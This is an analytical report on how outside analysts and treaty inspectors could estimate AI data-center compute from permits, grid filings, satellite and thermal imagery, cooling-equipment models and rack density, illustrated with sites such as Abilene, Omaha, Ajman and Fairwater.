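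Tax-abatement agreements, in which a local government lowers a company's taxes in return for investment, can be useful if they state how much the company plans to spend. Epoch AI's cost model assumes $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networks and $12 billion for the land, building and utilities. A $3 billion investment would therefore correspond to 79 MW of IT power (about 54,000 H100s) if it included the servers, or 250 MW (about 172,000 H100s) if it did not. The analyst therefore has to check what the agreement counts as investment.

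### Who can read the filings

American permits are unusually useful to outsiders because many local governments put them in searchable online databases. Access varies by place, and grid requests are much less open than permits. ERCOT publishes totals for its queue and combines categories with fewer than five customers so that nobody can identify those customers.

In Europe, some generator permits are public, unlike the energy reports for individual sites. The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive requires a public permit for combustion plants that can burn 50 MW or more of fuel. At 40% efficiency, 50 MW of fuel produces 20 MW of electricity, so the backup generators at a large data center should have a public permit.

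Epoch AI notes that permit rules differ especially between countries, and most of the sites in its database are American. An analyst studying China or the Gulf states, where governments control official information more tightly, should not count on finding the equivalent of an Ohio turbine permit. A secret site may have no public permit in any country, because the government that makes the declaration can also exempt a project from filing or keep the file closed. The absence of a permit is therefore very weak evidence that a data center does not exist.

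### When a filing sets an upper limit

A connection request doesn't give an upper limit on the number of chips at a site, because the developer may file another request or add its own generators. An approved connection gives a better limit, as long as the utility enforces it or the substation cannot deliver more, but the analyst must add every other source of power. A site with a 60 MW connection and 50 MW of gas turbines could use 110 MW, enough for 58,200 H100s under the assumptions in the worked example. A strict limit would also include the diesel generators, since an operator willing to break its permit could run them continuously, although the fuel deliveries would be hard to hide.

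The assumptions also have to favor a high count. With Google's average PUE of 1.09 instead of 1.3, the same 110 MW could support 69,400 H100s, and more if the operator lowered the power limit on each chip. The limit only holds until the site gets a larger connection or more turbines, so an inspector would need to see amendments as well as the original filings. If a government declared 20,000 H100s there, the declaration would be consistent with these records, but the site could have enough power for at least 49,000 more.

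## Satellite and aerial imagery of construction and operation

Other countries can photograph a building site from orbit even if the host government publishes no permits. Most of the satellites they use are optical, meaning they record reflected sunlight as a camera does. The images show the outside of a building and the land around it. How much an analyst can recognize depends on the resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers.

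### What is visible at each resolution

The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites take images at a resolution of 10 meters. A data center of 100,000 square meters covers about 1,000 pixels in such an image, while a backup generator is too small to make out. Epoch AI uses Sentinel-2 to see when a developer clears the land and when the roofs go on, because the images are free, frequent and up to date.

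Janosov, in *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, used Sentinel-2 data to track plant cover and detected a construction break at 19 sites, dated between 2020 and 2025. Fourteen sites lost substantial greenery, and the loss stayed within each site's footprint. Vegetation would be a poorer guide in a desert, where developers have little to clear.

At 50-centimeter resolution, an analyst can pick out substations, rows of backup generators, gas turbines and the large fans on cooling towers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The smaller fans on air-cooled chillers only become distinct at 30 centimeters or finer. In a close-up image of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI counted 24 fans on each cooling unit, which helped it identify the units as air-cooled chillers.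 Analysts also use fan counts to estimate a site's power.

Recent high-resolution images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, which is a serious expense for a volunteer but trivial for a government. Clouds can hide a site in a rainy region for long periods. Drones and aircraft can fly beneath some clouds and photograph a building from the side in much finer detail, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a government can refuse to let them into its airspace.

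### Recognizing a data center

Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory:

- **Outdoor cooling equipment:** rectangular units with fans on top, usually around the building or on its roof.
- **Backup generators:** rectangular units in a row beside the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
- **A substation:** in the United States, usually a gray slab with boxes and cables on top.

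The main building is less distinctive because, like many warehouses, it is usually large with a pale, flat roof. The Federation of American Scientists suggests looking at the building's edges. If only trucks and loading areas are there, it is probably a warehouse.

In China, substations often stand inside a rectangular building, and the cables coming out of it may be the only visible sign of them. Operators in hot, dry places such as the United Arab Emirates may also put substations indoors to control the temperature. An analyst who had learned from American sites could mistake one of these buildings for storage. An analyst could also assume that a substation next to a data hall supplies it, when it may supply somebody else.

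Cooling equipment can also be hard to see, so a building without visible fans may still hold many AI chips. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own accelerators. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as equipment gets denser.

Analysts can recognize a data center much more easily when they know roughly where to look. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched images of the county and found a large area of cleared land. It compared the buildings there with those at a known Amazon site in Indiana and found that they matched.

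Sources disagree about whether analysts could find large data centers by searching a whole country without a lead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes them as discoverable because their cooling equipment is hard to hide, whereas the Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could find them from scratch. Epoch AI's own successes don't settle the question, because it usually starts from news reports, company announcements or existing databases, none of which would exist for a secret site.

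### Dating the construction

The Federation of American Scientists divides construction into eight visible stages: site clearing, data hall planning, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installation of cooling and substations, and commissioning. An analyst can date a stage to the interval between the last image without it and the first image with it. Sentinel-2 can narrow that interval for clearing and roofing, but the analyst will probably have to buy images to date the cooling equipment. Commissioning is the hardest stage to date because much of the testing happens indoors.

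Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, to November 2021 and the opening of the first building to April 2024. Among the sites in Epoch AI's database at its launch, the time from the start of construction to a capacity of 1 GW ranged from one year, which was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, to 3.6 years. Images can also show a pause in construction, as they did at the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025.

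Images taken before the roof covers the foundations can show their layout, which sometimes indicates where the rows of racks will stand. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using the foundations to estimate how many rows the hall will hold. Even a count of racks would give only a loose estimate of the number of chips.

### The Ajman data center

Khazna Data Centers, a company in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100 MW AI data center in the emirate of Ajman in October 2024. Zawya's *The largest single building data center in the UAE at 100MW* reported that the company aimed to have it operating by the third quarter of 2025. MEED's *Construction begins on Khazna data centre in Ajman* (2024) reported that the builder, Laing O'Rourke, had started work and would take 15 months, which would put completion in January 2026. Khazna may have intended to open part of the site first.

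The Federation of American Scientists compared Khazna's announcements with images taken between May 2024 and November 2025:

| Date | Khazna's announcement | What the images show |
|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2024 | None yet | Two fenced construction yards and temporary storage units |
| October 14, 2024 | | The site's outline and a dark line of disturbed ground |
| Mid-October 2024 | Has broken ground; will be operational by the third quarter of 2025 | |
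| November 16, 2024 | | The dark line is a road in its early stages |
| April 3, 2025 | | Incomplete foundations, with bare ground to the east |
| April 21, 2025 | Steel structures are complete; initial phase due in December 2026 | |
| May 28 and June 10, 2025 | | Pale material, probably concrete slabs, on top of a dark foundation layer |
| August 22, 2025 | | Thin metal structures nearing completion; foundations still exposed at the eastern end |
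| November 13, 2025 | | Significant progress on the roof |

The images support the claim that Khazna had broken ground. Even the free Sentinel-2 image from October 14 was good enough to check it.

The claim about steel holds up less well. MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects* repeated it, and TechAfrica News wrote "With the steel structures now complete". The April 3 image was taken 18 days before the announcement, so it does not disprove the claim on its own. But the builders were still working on the foundations in late May, and the metal structures were only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It could, for example, have meant steel that had been made but not yet put up. An AI agreement that required governments to report construction milestones would have to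 define each one by something an image can show.

The opening date also slipped from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026, and the later date covers only the "initial project phase". The first schedule was ambitious. Khazna allowed less than 12 months from the announcement, whereas the Federation of American Scientists puts the usual time from concept to commissioning at 18 to 30 months.

Epoch AI has used the building in Ajman to estimate when OpenAI's Stargate site in the UAE will open. In November 2025, it judged that the first two Stargate buildings were three to six months behind the one in Ajman but progressing faster, and it forecast that they would also open in December 2026. Comparing the site with a similar building nearby is reasonable, but a further delay at Ajman would cast doubt on both dates.

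The images could not show whether Khazna's 100 MW was IT power or facility power. According to Channel Post MEA's *Khazna Awarded Tier III Certification for Ajman Data Center in UAE*, the design has 20 halls with 5 MW of IT capacity each, so the figure is IT power. Under the worked example's assumptions, that is enough for about 68,800 H100s. Treating the 100 MW as facility power would lower the estimate to 52,900.

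### Signs that a finished site is running

A finished data center looks much the same from above whether or not it is switched on, so Epoch AI was right to hedge when it concluded from a September 26, 2025 image that the first two buildings at Abilene were "likely fully operational".

Turning fans are good evidence that the cooling system is on, but a satellite photograph is a still image, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that analysts cannot determine fan speed from it. Video can show the fans turning, and Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video to establish when a data center is operating, though this requires being able to fly near the site.

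A visible vapor plume above a cooling tower suggests that the tower is removing heat, because the warm, moist air it releases can condense when it meets colder air. The absence of a plume is weak evidence that a site is idle. On a hot, dry day, a tower can work at full load without a visible plume, and air-cooled equipment produces none because it doesn't evaporate water.

Parked cars are weaker evidence. *The Unseen Progress*, a blog post by SynMax, which sells satellite analysis, describes locating parking lots and identifying vehicles at a Google campus in Council Bluffs. As the Federation of American Scientists points out, cars only show that staff are probably on site. They may also belong to construction workers, in which case a full parking lot could mean the building is unfinished.

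If a data center runs on gas turbines, their exhaust can show that they are running. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used NASA's TEMPO satellite instrument to detect nitrogen oxides from the gas plant that supplies xAI's Colossus 2 data center. TEMPO covers the contiguous United States every hour, but its pixels measure 2 by 4.5 kilometers, so it cannot show which building uses the electricity. Estimating power output from the exhaust would also require the turbines' emission rate, which depends on their pollution controls.

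### Measuring heat from orbit

Thermal infrared satellites measure radiation from warm surfaces, so they can detect activity that a photograph would miss. SatVu, a British company, sells thermal images at a resolution of 3.5 meters. Its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that the images can show when a data center starts up, often days or weeks before the public announcement, and which of its substations and cooling units are active. The company gives no estimate in megawatts and no error rate.

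SatVu's example is a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. In *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, the company says that heat from the chillers, transformers and electrical yards distinguishes the active parts of the site from the dormant ones. That would help an analyst assess a half-empty data center. However, Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the image came from SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1, before its camera failed. ESA's *About HotSat-1* gives the satellite's working life as June to December 2023. The published evidence is therefore a 2023 image of a site that was not running AI.

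SatVu launched a replacement, HotSat-2, in March 2026. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presents the satellite's first images, which cover three energy sites in Cuba, India and Australia. HotSat-2 imaged the Cuban refinery two days before the government announced the refinery's first products. This is encouraging for detecting when a facility starts up, but it isn't a test on a data center. SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported in June that the satellite had entered commercial service, so such a test is now possible.

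SatVu also advertises monitoring "regardless of weather", which is hard to reconcile with the effect of clouds on thermal infrared. Alfouly (2026), in *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature*, explains that clouds absorb radiation from the ground and emit their own at a lower temperature, so the satellite measures the top of the cloud. Thin cloud lets some of the ground's radiation through and makes the surface seem cooler than it is. A working data center could then look less active, which would help a government hide it.

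Nobody appears to have published a method for converting a data center's thermal image into megawatts with a stated error. Researchers have studied data-center heat as an environmental problem, and *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) cites one such study, *The data heat island effect*. But sunlight, wind and the surrounding surfaces also affect the temperature around a building, so that temperature is not a measurement of the building's power.

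Estimating a data center's heat output from a thermal image is difficult because most of the heat leaves in moving air or water vapor, while the satellite measures radiation from surfaces. Suppose a data center has 10,000 square meters of cooling equipment at 50°C in surroundings at 30°C. By the standard law for thermal radiation, each square meter gives off at most about 140 W more than its surroundings, or 1.4 MW in total. If the site produces 100 MW of heat, the satellite can directly measure at most about 1.4% of it. The analyst would have to infer the rest from the airflow, which depends on fan speed, and the image does not show fan speed.

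Calibration might get around this problem. If an operator let researchers compare thermal images with meter readings at several loads and in different weather, the researchers could measure the error. But the result might apply only to sites with similar cooling equipment.

### Heim and Pilz's objection

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing power and AI policy, questioned how much satellite images could help track the spread of computing power. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, they argued that it is difficult to determine the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from an image.

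The Federation of American Scientists says optical images can verify construction and visible infrastructure and support broad estimates of capacity, although they cannot show chips or other indoor equipment. Its example for construction is Ajman. For infrastructure, it uses xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, where aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines although the permits covered 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12.

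Counting turbines is a good model for checking a declaration because an inspector can compare the number in the image directly with the declared number. This works because turbines stand outdoors, so it doesn't answer the objection about chips, which are indoors.

The evidence on capacity is more mixed. The local utility had published an image of the Memphis site with a planned substation labeled as 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists saw a third substation of about the same size and inferred that it could also supply 150 MW. The utility's later plan to deliver another 150 MW supported the estimate. But the original figure came from the utility's label, and an analyst with only an unlabeled image would have had much less evidence for the estimate.

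Heim and Pilz therefore seem to be right about the number and type of chips, and about power consumption. Images are more useful for estimating capacity, especially since Epoch AI began estimating it from cooling equipment. A capacity estimate still gives only an upper limit on the number of chips.

### The smallest site that stands out

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents by their rule of thumb, but may miss smaller ones.

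A 10 MW facility can fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square meters, or 20 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image. What makes it unusual is the amount of cooling equipment for a building of that size. Smaller data centers use the same kinds of equipment as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. Koopmanschap and Barten compared three sizes, using American building statistics and a 2023 estimate of the world's data centers by Pilz and Heim:

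| Facility power | Typical cooling | How common the equipment is in US commercial buildings | Data centers worldwide above this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3% of buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower | 335–1,325 |
| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 3% of buildings, with 19% of all floor space, have central chillers | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
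| 100 kW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of buildings have them | 10,000–30,000 |

A 100 kW data center fits inside a 12-meter shipping container. The draft treaty's limit is 16 H100s, which would need about 30 kW of facility power under the worked example's assumptions, so satellite images would be almost useless for enforcing it.

Electricity records don't make small sites much easier to find. A steady load of 10 MW could also come from a smelter, a paper mill, a large hospital or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US Energy Information Administration has identified. The United States has millions of commercial customers with loads similar to that of a 100 kW site. Combining imagery with electricity records can still help, since an ordinary-looking building with an unusually large and steady load would deserve a closer look.

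The 10 MW limit comes from a single test of an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer. The classifier found every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed the four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The test therefore doesn't show whether the classifier can detect data centers between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

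The limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten think that deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents could go undetected, although the larger size would be difficult to hide. A government could also spread its chips over several small sites. Ten 3 MW buildings would hold about 15,900 H100s, and each would be smaller than the largest data center that Clymer's classifier missed.

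## Estimating power from cooling equipment

Each kilowatt of electricity servers use produces about one kilowatt of heat, as Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues (2025) note in *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2*. If the cooling cannot keep up, the servers slow down or shut off, so a data center cannot run much more IT equipment than its cooling can handle. An analyst who estimates the cooling capacity from an image can therefore estimate the maximum IT power the building could support.

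### How the heat gets out

Data Center Frontier's *Tech Explainer* divides cooling into three jobs: capturing heat from the servers, carrying it out of the room and releasing it outside. Normally, only the equipment that releases the heat has to be outdoors.

In most large data centers, a loop of water carries heat out of the hall. A chiller, which works like a very large refrigerator, cools the water and sends it back. Inside the chiller, a fluid called a refrigerant absorbs heat from the water and evaporates. A compressor raises the vapor's pressure and temperature, and a condenser transfers the heat to outside air or a second loop of water.

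An air-cooled chiller does all of this in one outdoor unit. The manufacturer Johnson Controls offers one with a capacity of up to 3.5 MW. A water-cooled chiller usually stands indoors and can handle 15 or even 20 MW, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. It sends its heat to a cooling tower outside, where some of the water evaporates and cools the rest. An image will usually show only the tower.

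A dry cooler's fans blow outside air over tubes of warm water. It has no refrigeration cycle, so it needs little electricity but cannot make the water colder than the air. An air-cooled condenser looks similar, but its tubes carry hot refrigerant from a compressor elsewhere. Small data centers often use room air conditioners that each have their own outdoor condenser and remove up to 100 kW of heat. One of these would be enough to cool the 16 H100s in the draft treaty's limit, which need about 23 kW of IT power.

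The Federation of American Scientists and Epoch AI describe how chillers and towers look in overhead images. Dry coolers and condensers are harder to tell apart:

| Equipment | How it releases heat | What an analyst sees from above |
|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chiller | Refrigerates the water and blows outside air over hot refrigerant coils | Rows of boxes, each with many small fans |
| Cooling tower | Evaporates some of the water | Rectangular blocks with a few large, round fan openings, sometimes with vapor above them |
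| Dry cooler | Blows outside air over tubes of warm water | Fans in rows on top of finned tubes |
| Air-cooled condenser | Blows outside air over tubes of hot refrigerant | Much the same as a dry cooler |

### Epoch AI's cooling model

Epoch AI first identifies the type of equipment, because units with very different capacities can use the same fan. It then counts the units and the fans on each one, and measures the diameter of the fans and the floor area of the unit.

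The next step is to convert these measurements into a cooling capacity. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and used regression, which fits a line to data, to relate capacity to size. Its published regression for air-cooled chillers uses the number of fans, and it has a separate model for cooling towers.

Two formulas then turn cooling capacity into power:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

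facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Cooling overhead is the ratio of cooling capacity to IT power. It is more than 1 because the cooling also has to remove heat from power supplies and lighting. It is less than the peak PUE because some of the facility's electricity, such as the power for outdoor fans, never heats the halls. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the overhead must be between 1 and 1.2, so a wrong guess within that range changes the estimate of IT power by at most about 20%.

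Suppose a site has 40 air-cooled chillers and the regression gives 2.5 MW for each, or 100 MW in total. Dividing by a cooling overhead of 1.1 gives 90.9 MW of IT power, enough for about 62,500 H100s under the worked example's assumptions. Multiplying the IT power by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives a facility power of 127 MW.

Fans are easy to count in a sharp image but harder to measure precisely. At a resolution of 30 centimeters, a 5.5-meter fan is about 18 pixels wide. An error of one pixel changes the measured diameter by 5% and the calculated area by 11%. If capacity rises in proportion to fan area, the capacity estimate will also be off by 11%.

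Comparing two similar buildings avoids some of these errors, because a mistake in the model would affect both in the same way. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Epoch AI noticed that the chillers on one building were slightly larger than on earlier buildings of the same design. It inferred that the building held the same number of servers, each using slightly more power, which fits NVIDIA's newer B300 chip and the timing of its sales. But a change of chiller model could also explain the larger chillers in the image.

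### Google's Omaha building

Epoch AI illustrates the model with a building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska. The image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower.

Epoch AI checks this figure against a permit document, which gives the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry's standard conversion is three gallons per minute to one cooling-tower ton, and one cooling-tower ton is 15,000 BTU per hour, or 4,396 W. The capacity in the permit is therefore 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, and the model's estimate is within 1% of that.

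This is good evidence that Epoch AI can work out a tower's nominal capacity from its size. It is weaker evidence about the building's power, because the permit lists the water flow, and converting that to heat assumes the water cools by 10°F (5.6°C) in the tower. If the water cooled by half as much, the same flow would carry away half the heat.

A cooling tower may also be removing heat that did not come from the halls. A tower connected to a chiller must also remove the heat from the chiller's compressor, so a cooling-tower ton is defined as 25% larger than a chiller ton, which is 12,000 BTU per hour. If Google's towers serve chillers, the 211.7 MW would correspond to about 169 MW of heat from the building.

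Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists 79 MW of IT power for each of the three buildings now operating, much less than the 175 MW or more that the tower count and a peak PUE of 1.2 would imply. Spare equipment can explain only part of the difference, because subtracting the compressor heat and treating one of the seven towers as a spare still leaves about 145 MW. Epoch AI also used regulatory filings and information about chips at this site, which presumably lowered its estimate.

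Epoch AI's *Google Papillion* (2026) gives the same 79 MW per building for another Google site in Nebraska, which has seven towers per building. If 79 MW is right, an analyst with only the image would have overestimated the number of chips by more than a factor of two, even with a nearly perfect figure for the towers' capacity.

### How accurate the model is

Based on product specifications, Epoch AI reports that actual cooling capacity could be between half and twice the model's estimate, depending on conditions such as operating temperatures. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice, and its estimates were almost exact in the two cases where it obtained the actual capacity.

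Omaha appears to be one of those two cases, so the two cases test the regression but not the step from cooling capacity to IT power. For other sites, Epoch AI compared the model's estimates with less direct evidence, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. The estimates were between 77% and 118% of these reference values.

That range probably makes the model look more accurate than it is. Epoch AI notes that the largest error was higher before it tuned the model, partly on the reference data, so errors at a new site could be larger. The usual way to avoid this problem is to tune the model on some sites and measure its error on the others. The reference values are also uncertain, since calculating a site's power from its chips requires assumptions about how much power the surrounding equipment uses.

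Epoch AI has a more cautious figure from an additional analysis. It expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value, which is a wider range than it found in the tuned cases. The table applies this to an estimate of 100 MW of IT power, with every building full of H100s:

| | IT power | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the 80% range | 71 MW | 49,100 |
| Estimate | 100 MW | 68,800 |
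| Upper end of the 80% range | 140 MW | 96,300 |
| Upper end if the specifications' factor of 2 applies | 200 MW | 137,600 |

When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, it wrote that it could estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". A factor of 1.4 is impressive for an estimate from a photograph, but a government with 68,800 H100s could declare 50,000 and still be inside the 80% range. An inspector could not detect that false declaration from this evidence alone. For a reliable upper limit, the inspector would also need a margin wider than 1.4, because one estimate in five is expected to fall outside that range.

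### The Wisconsin error

Epoch AI's error figures are of little use if the analyst has misidentified the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Its cooling-tower model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW, which Epoch AI recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size before it learned what the equipment was.

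Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure* describes 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 meters) across, that cool large heat-exchanger fins along the outside of a Microsoft data center. The fans are slightly bigger than those on Google's cooling towers in Omaha, but a dry surface releases much less heat into the passing air than evaporating water does. If all 172 fans serve the site's first building, Epoch AI's current estimate implies about 2 MW of IT power per fan, compared with 5.6 MW at Omaha.

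Company documents can help an analyst avoid this mistake. Microsoft (2025) wrote that its new facilities in southeast Wisconsin would use mostly zero-water cooling, so most of the equipment is probably not evaporative towers. The exact type can still be uncertain. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, describes the same equipment as closed-loop dry coolers, not condensers. The type affects the estimate because a compressor can make the refrigerant in a condenser much hotter than the cooling water in a dry cooler, and a hotter coil releases more heat for the same airflow.

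Epoch AI's estimate for the site continued to change. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) put each building at around 1 GW and the planned four-building site at 3.3 GW, with a warning that these figures were more speculative than its others. Eight months later, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) put the first building's IT power at 369 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.2, that is 443 MW of facility power, which is less than half the earlier per-building figure and close to the 450 MW that Lockwood estimated for the data center from photographs.

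Epoch AI no longer lists the cooling model among its methods for the Wisconsin site. The model still appears in Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, alongside drone images.

Epoch AI noticed the Wisconsin error because the building was too small for 1.5 GW and Microsoft had published information about it. A smaller error, such as confusing two types of dry cooling equipment, might produce a believable number, and a secret site would have no published company documents to correct it.

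### Buildings without visible cooling

Epoch AI's model doesn't cover standard Amazon data centers, which have no obvious fans outside, so an analyst has to use other evidence, such as backup generators. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* mentions plans for 238 emergency diesel generators at one data center in Project Rainier, a group of sites that Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic. If each generator supplied 2.5 MW, they could support 595 MW of facility power, minus any spares.

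The same article argues that the most power-dense buildings need outdoor cooling equipment because blowing hot air out through the walls does not remove enough heat. A government that wanted to hide a site could still avoid chillers and towers by piping hot water into a river. The United States regulates such discharges under the Clean Water Act because they can harm wildlife, but a government could exempt its own project. Releasing 100 MW of heat this way would warm about 2.4 cubic meters of water per second by 10°C. The pipes would be much less conspicuous than a row of cooling towers, although a thermal satellite might detect the warm water.

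### Spare units and hot days

Operators install spare cooling units so they can repair one without shutting down servers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that data centers typically have one or two more indoor cooling units than they need. If operators do the same outdoors, two spares among 40 chillers would make the power estimate 5% too high, while two among ten would make it 25% too high. Spares therefore inflate the estimate more at sites with a few large cooling towers than at sites with long rows of chillers.

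An operator may also choose to run each unit below its maximum. Trane's *1 GW AI Factory Reference Design* shows the same air-cooled chiller at 850 tons (3.0 MW) in one design and 730 tons (2.6 MW) in another. The lower setting uses less electricity for cooling, but the operator has to buy more chillers. An analyst who assumed 850 tons at a site designed for 730 would overestimate the cooling capacity by 16%.

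A chiller removes less heat on a hot day, so a developer in the United Arab Emirates needs more chillers than a developer in Norway for the same servers. A model that assumed the same capacity per chiller in both places would tend to overestimate the power of the site in the Emirates and underestimate the power of the one in Norway. ASHRAE's *Data center with CRAH and air chiller in 5A*, a worked example from an American engineering society, adjusts the chiller's capacity for the temperatures of the outside air and the chilled water.

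Chillers can remove more heat when they don't have to make the water as cold. Older halls often use water at 7°C, a temperature that designers adopted from office buildings, but many newer halls use warmer water. An analyst who relied on cold-water specifications could therefore underestimate the number of servers a new hall can support.

Developers size cooling equipment for the hottest days, so it has spare capacity for the rest of the year. A government could install more chips than the equipment can cool on those days and switch some off during hot weather. Cooling capacity therefore sets a strict limit on the IT power a site can use at a given temperature, but a looser limit on the number of chips it can hold.

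In cold weather, some systems can switch off their compressors and let the outside air cool the water directly, which engineers call free cooling. Their coils and fans are usually still visible. Other systems bring outside air into the halls and may have no chillers or towers to count. Around a tenth of the Fairwater site in Wisconsin uses outside air with evaporative cooling. Data Center Frontier reports that this part houses older or general-purpose servers, so leaving it out would barely affect an estimate of the site's AI chips.

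### Cooling that is installed but not in use

Some images also show which units are running. A satellite camera may record different colors at slightly different moments, so a turning fan can leave colored marks in the image. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* uses such marks as part of its evidence that a Huawei building in Horinger, China, is operating. The marks show that a fan is moving, but not how much heat it is removing.

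Operators also have a reason to run many fans slowly. Two fans at half speed move as much air as one at full speed but use a quarter of the electricity, because a fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed. A site with every fan turning may therefore be running well below full load.

A motionless fan can also be misleading. In an image of Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, China, from December 23, 2025, some of the newly installed chillers appeared to have snow in their fan openings. Epoch AI inferred that these chillers were off, because warm air would have melted the snow (note republished in Globaia, 2026). That inference is reasonable, but the servers may still have been running, since a building needs fewer chillers in midwinter.

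Thermal drone images give more detail by showing which parts of the cooling equipment are warm. Microsoft announced on June 23, 2026 that its first Fairwater facility was fully operational. SynMax examined thermal drone images of the Wisconsin site from August 20 and found that only some sections of the cooling equipment were clearly warm. It concluded that the equipment was running at partial load or that the load was still increasing. An analyst who estimated consumption from all the installed cooling would have overestimated the site's power use that day.

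### Comparing cooling with a declared number

A rough estimate of cooling capacity can disprove a claim that is far too high. After Elon Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, Epoch AI researchers published a satellite image that suggested only 350 MW of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Even if the true capacity were twice that, it would be only 700 MW.

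Cooling is less useful for testing whether a declaration is too low. If a government declared 20,000 H100s at a site with an estimated 100 MW of IT power capacity, the declared chips would need only 29 MW. Even at the lower end of Epoch AI's range, the site would still have 42 MW of unexplained capacity. An inspector would have a good reason to visit, but the surplus could have an innocent explanation.

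In Melbourne, for example, the company Firmus runs an AI project in part of a building. By May 2026, the roof had 53 air-cooled chillers with 20 fans each, up from 30 the previous October. Firmus had announced 18,400 AI chips, which Epoch AI estimates need 41 MW of IT power. Each chiller would have to remove less than 1 MW of heat to cool them. Epoch AI judged that the chillers were more than enough for the announced chips but kept the announced number because nobody had publicly confirmed any others. In Atlanta, xAI has about 12,400 accelerators in a building it shares with other tenants, so Epoch AI did not attribute all of the building's cooling to xAI.

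## Separating AI halls from ordinary data centers

Firmus in Melbourne and xAI in Atlanta each occupy only part of a building. To count the accelerators in such a building, an analyst needs its AI share, the part of its IT power that goes to AI. A megawatt of IT power can run about 690 H100s under the worked example's assumptions, but it can instead run websites, file storage or a Bitcoin mine, none of which needs an accelerator that an agreement would count. Bitcoin miners use specialized chips, but those chips can only perform the calculation that mining requires.

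Rack density, the power per equipment rack, is the most promising way to tell AI halls from ordinary data centers, because accelerators use far more power than ordinary servers in the same space.

### How dense AI racks are

In *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 800 data-center owners and operators and asked for the most common rack density at each site. The answers averaged just over 11 kW, or 7.8 kW without a few very dense sites. The most frequent answer was 4–5 kW, and 76% of sites had no rack of 30 kW or more.

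AI racks are mostly well above these levels. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, which fills one rack with 72 GPUs, needs about 132 kW. This estimate multiplies 1,200 W per GPU by a server overhead factor of 1.53, which is Epoch AI's combined factor of 1.74 divided by the 1.14 it includes for equipment outside the server. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 spreads 384 Ascend accelerators over 16 racks, and SemiAnalysis puts its total power at about 559 kW, or 35 kW per rack. Four of those racks hold only network switches, so the others are denser than the average. Huawei's reference designs for AI data centers include halls with 50, 70 or 132 kW per AI rack.

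| Rack | Power |
|---|---|
| Most frequent answer in the Uptime survey | 4–5 kW |
| One DGX H100 server | 10.2 kW |
| Average answer in the Uptime survey | just over 11 kW |
| CloudMatrix 384, average of all racks | 35 kW |
| Four DGX H100 servers | 40.8 kW |
| Huawei's AI hall designs | 50, 70 or 132 kW |
| GB200 NVL72 | about 132 kW |

A threshold of 30 kW per rack would separate all full AI racks from most ordinary racks, but one of 50 kW would miss full racks of H100s.

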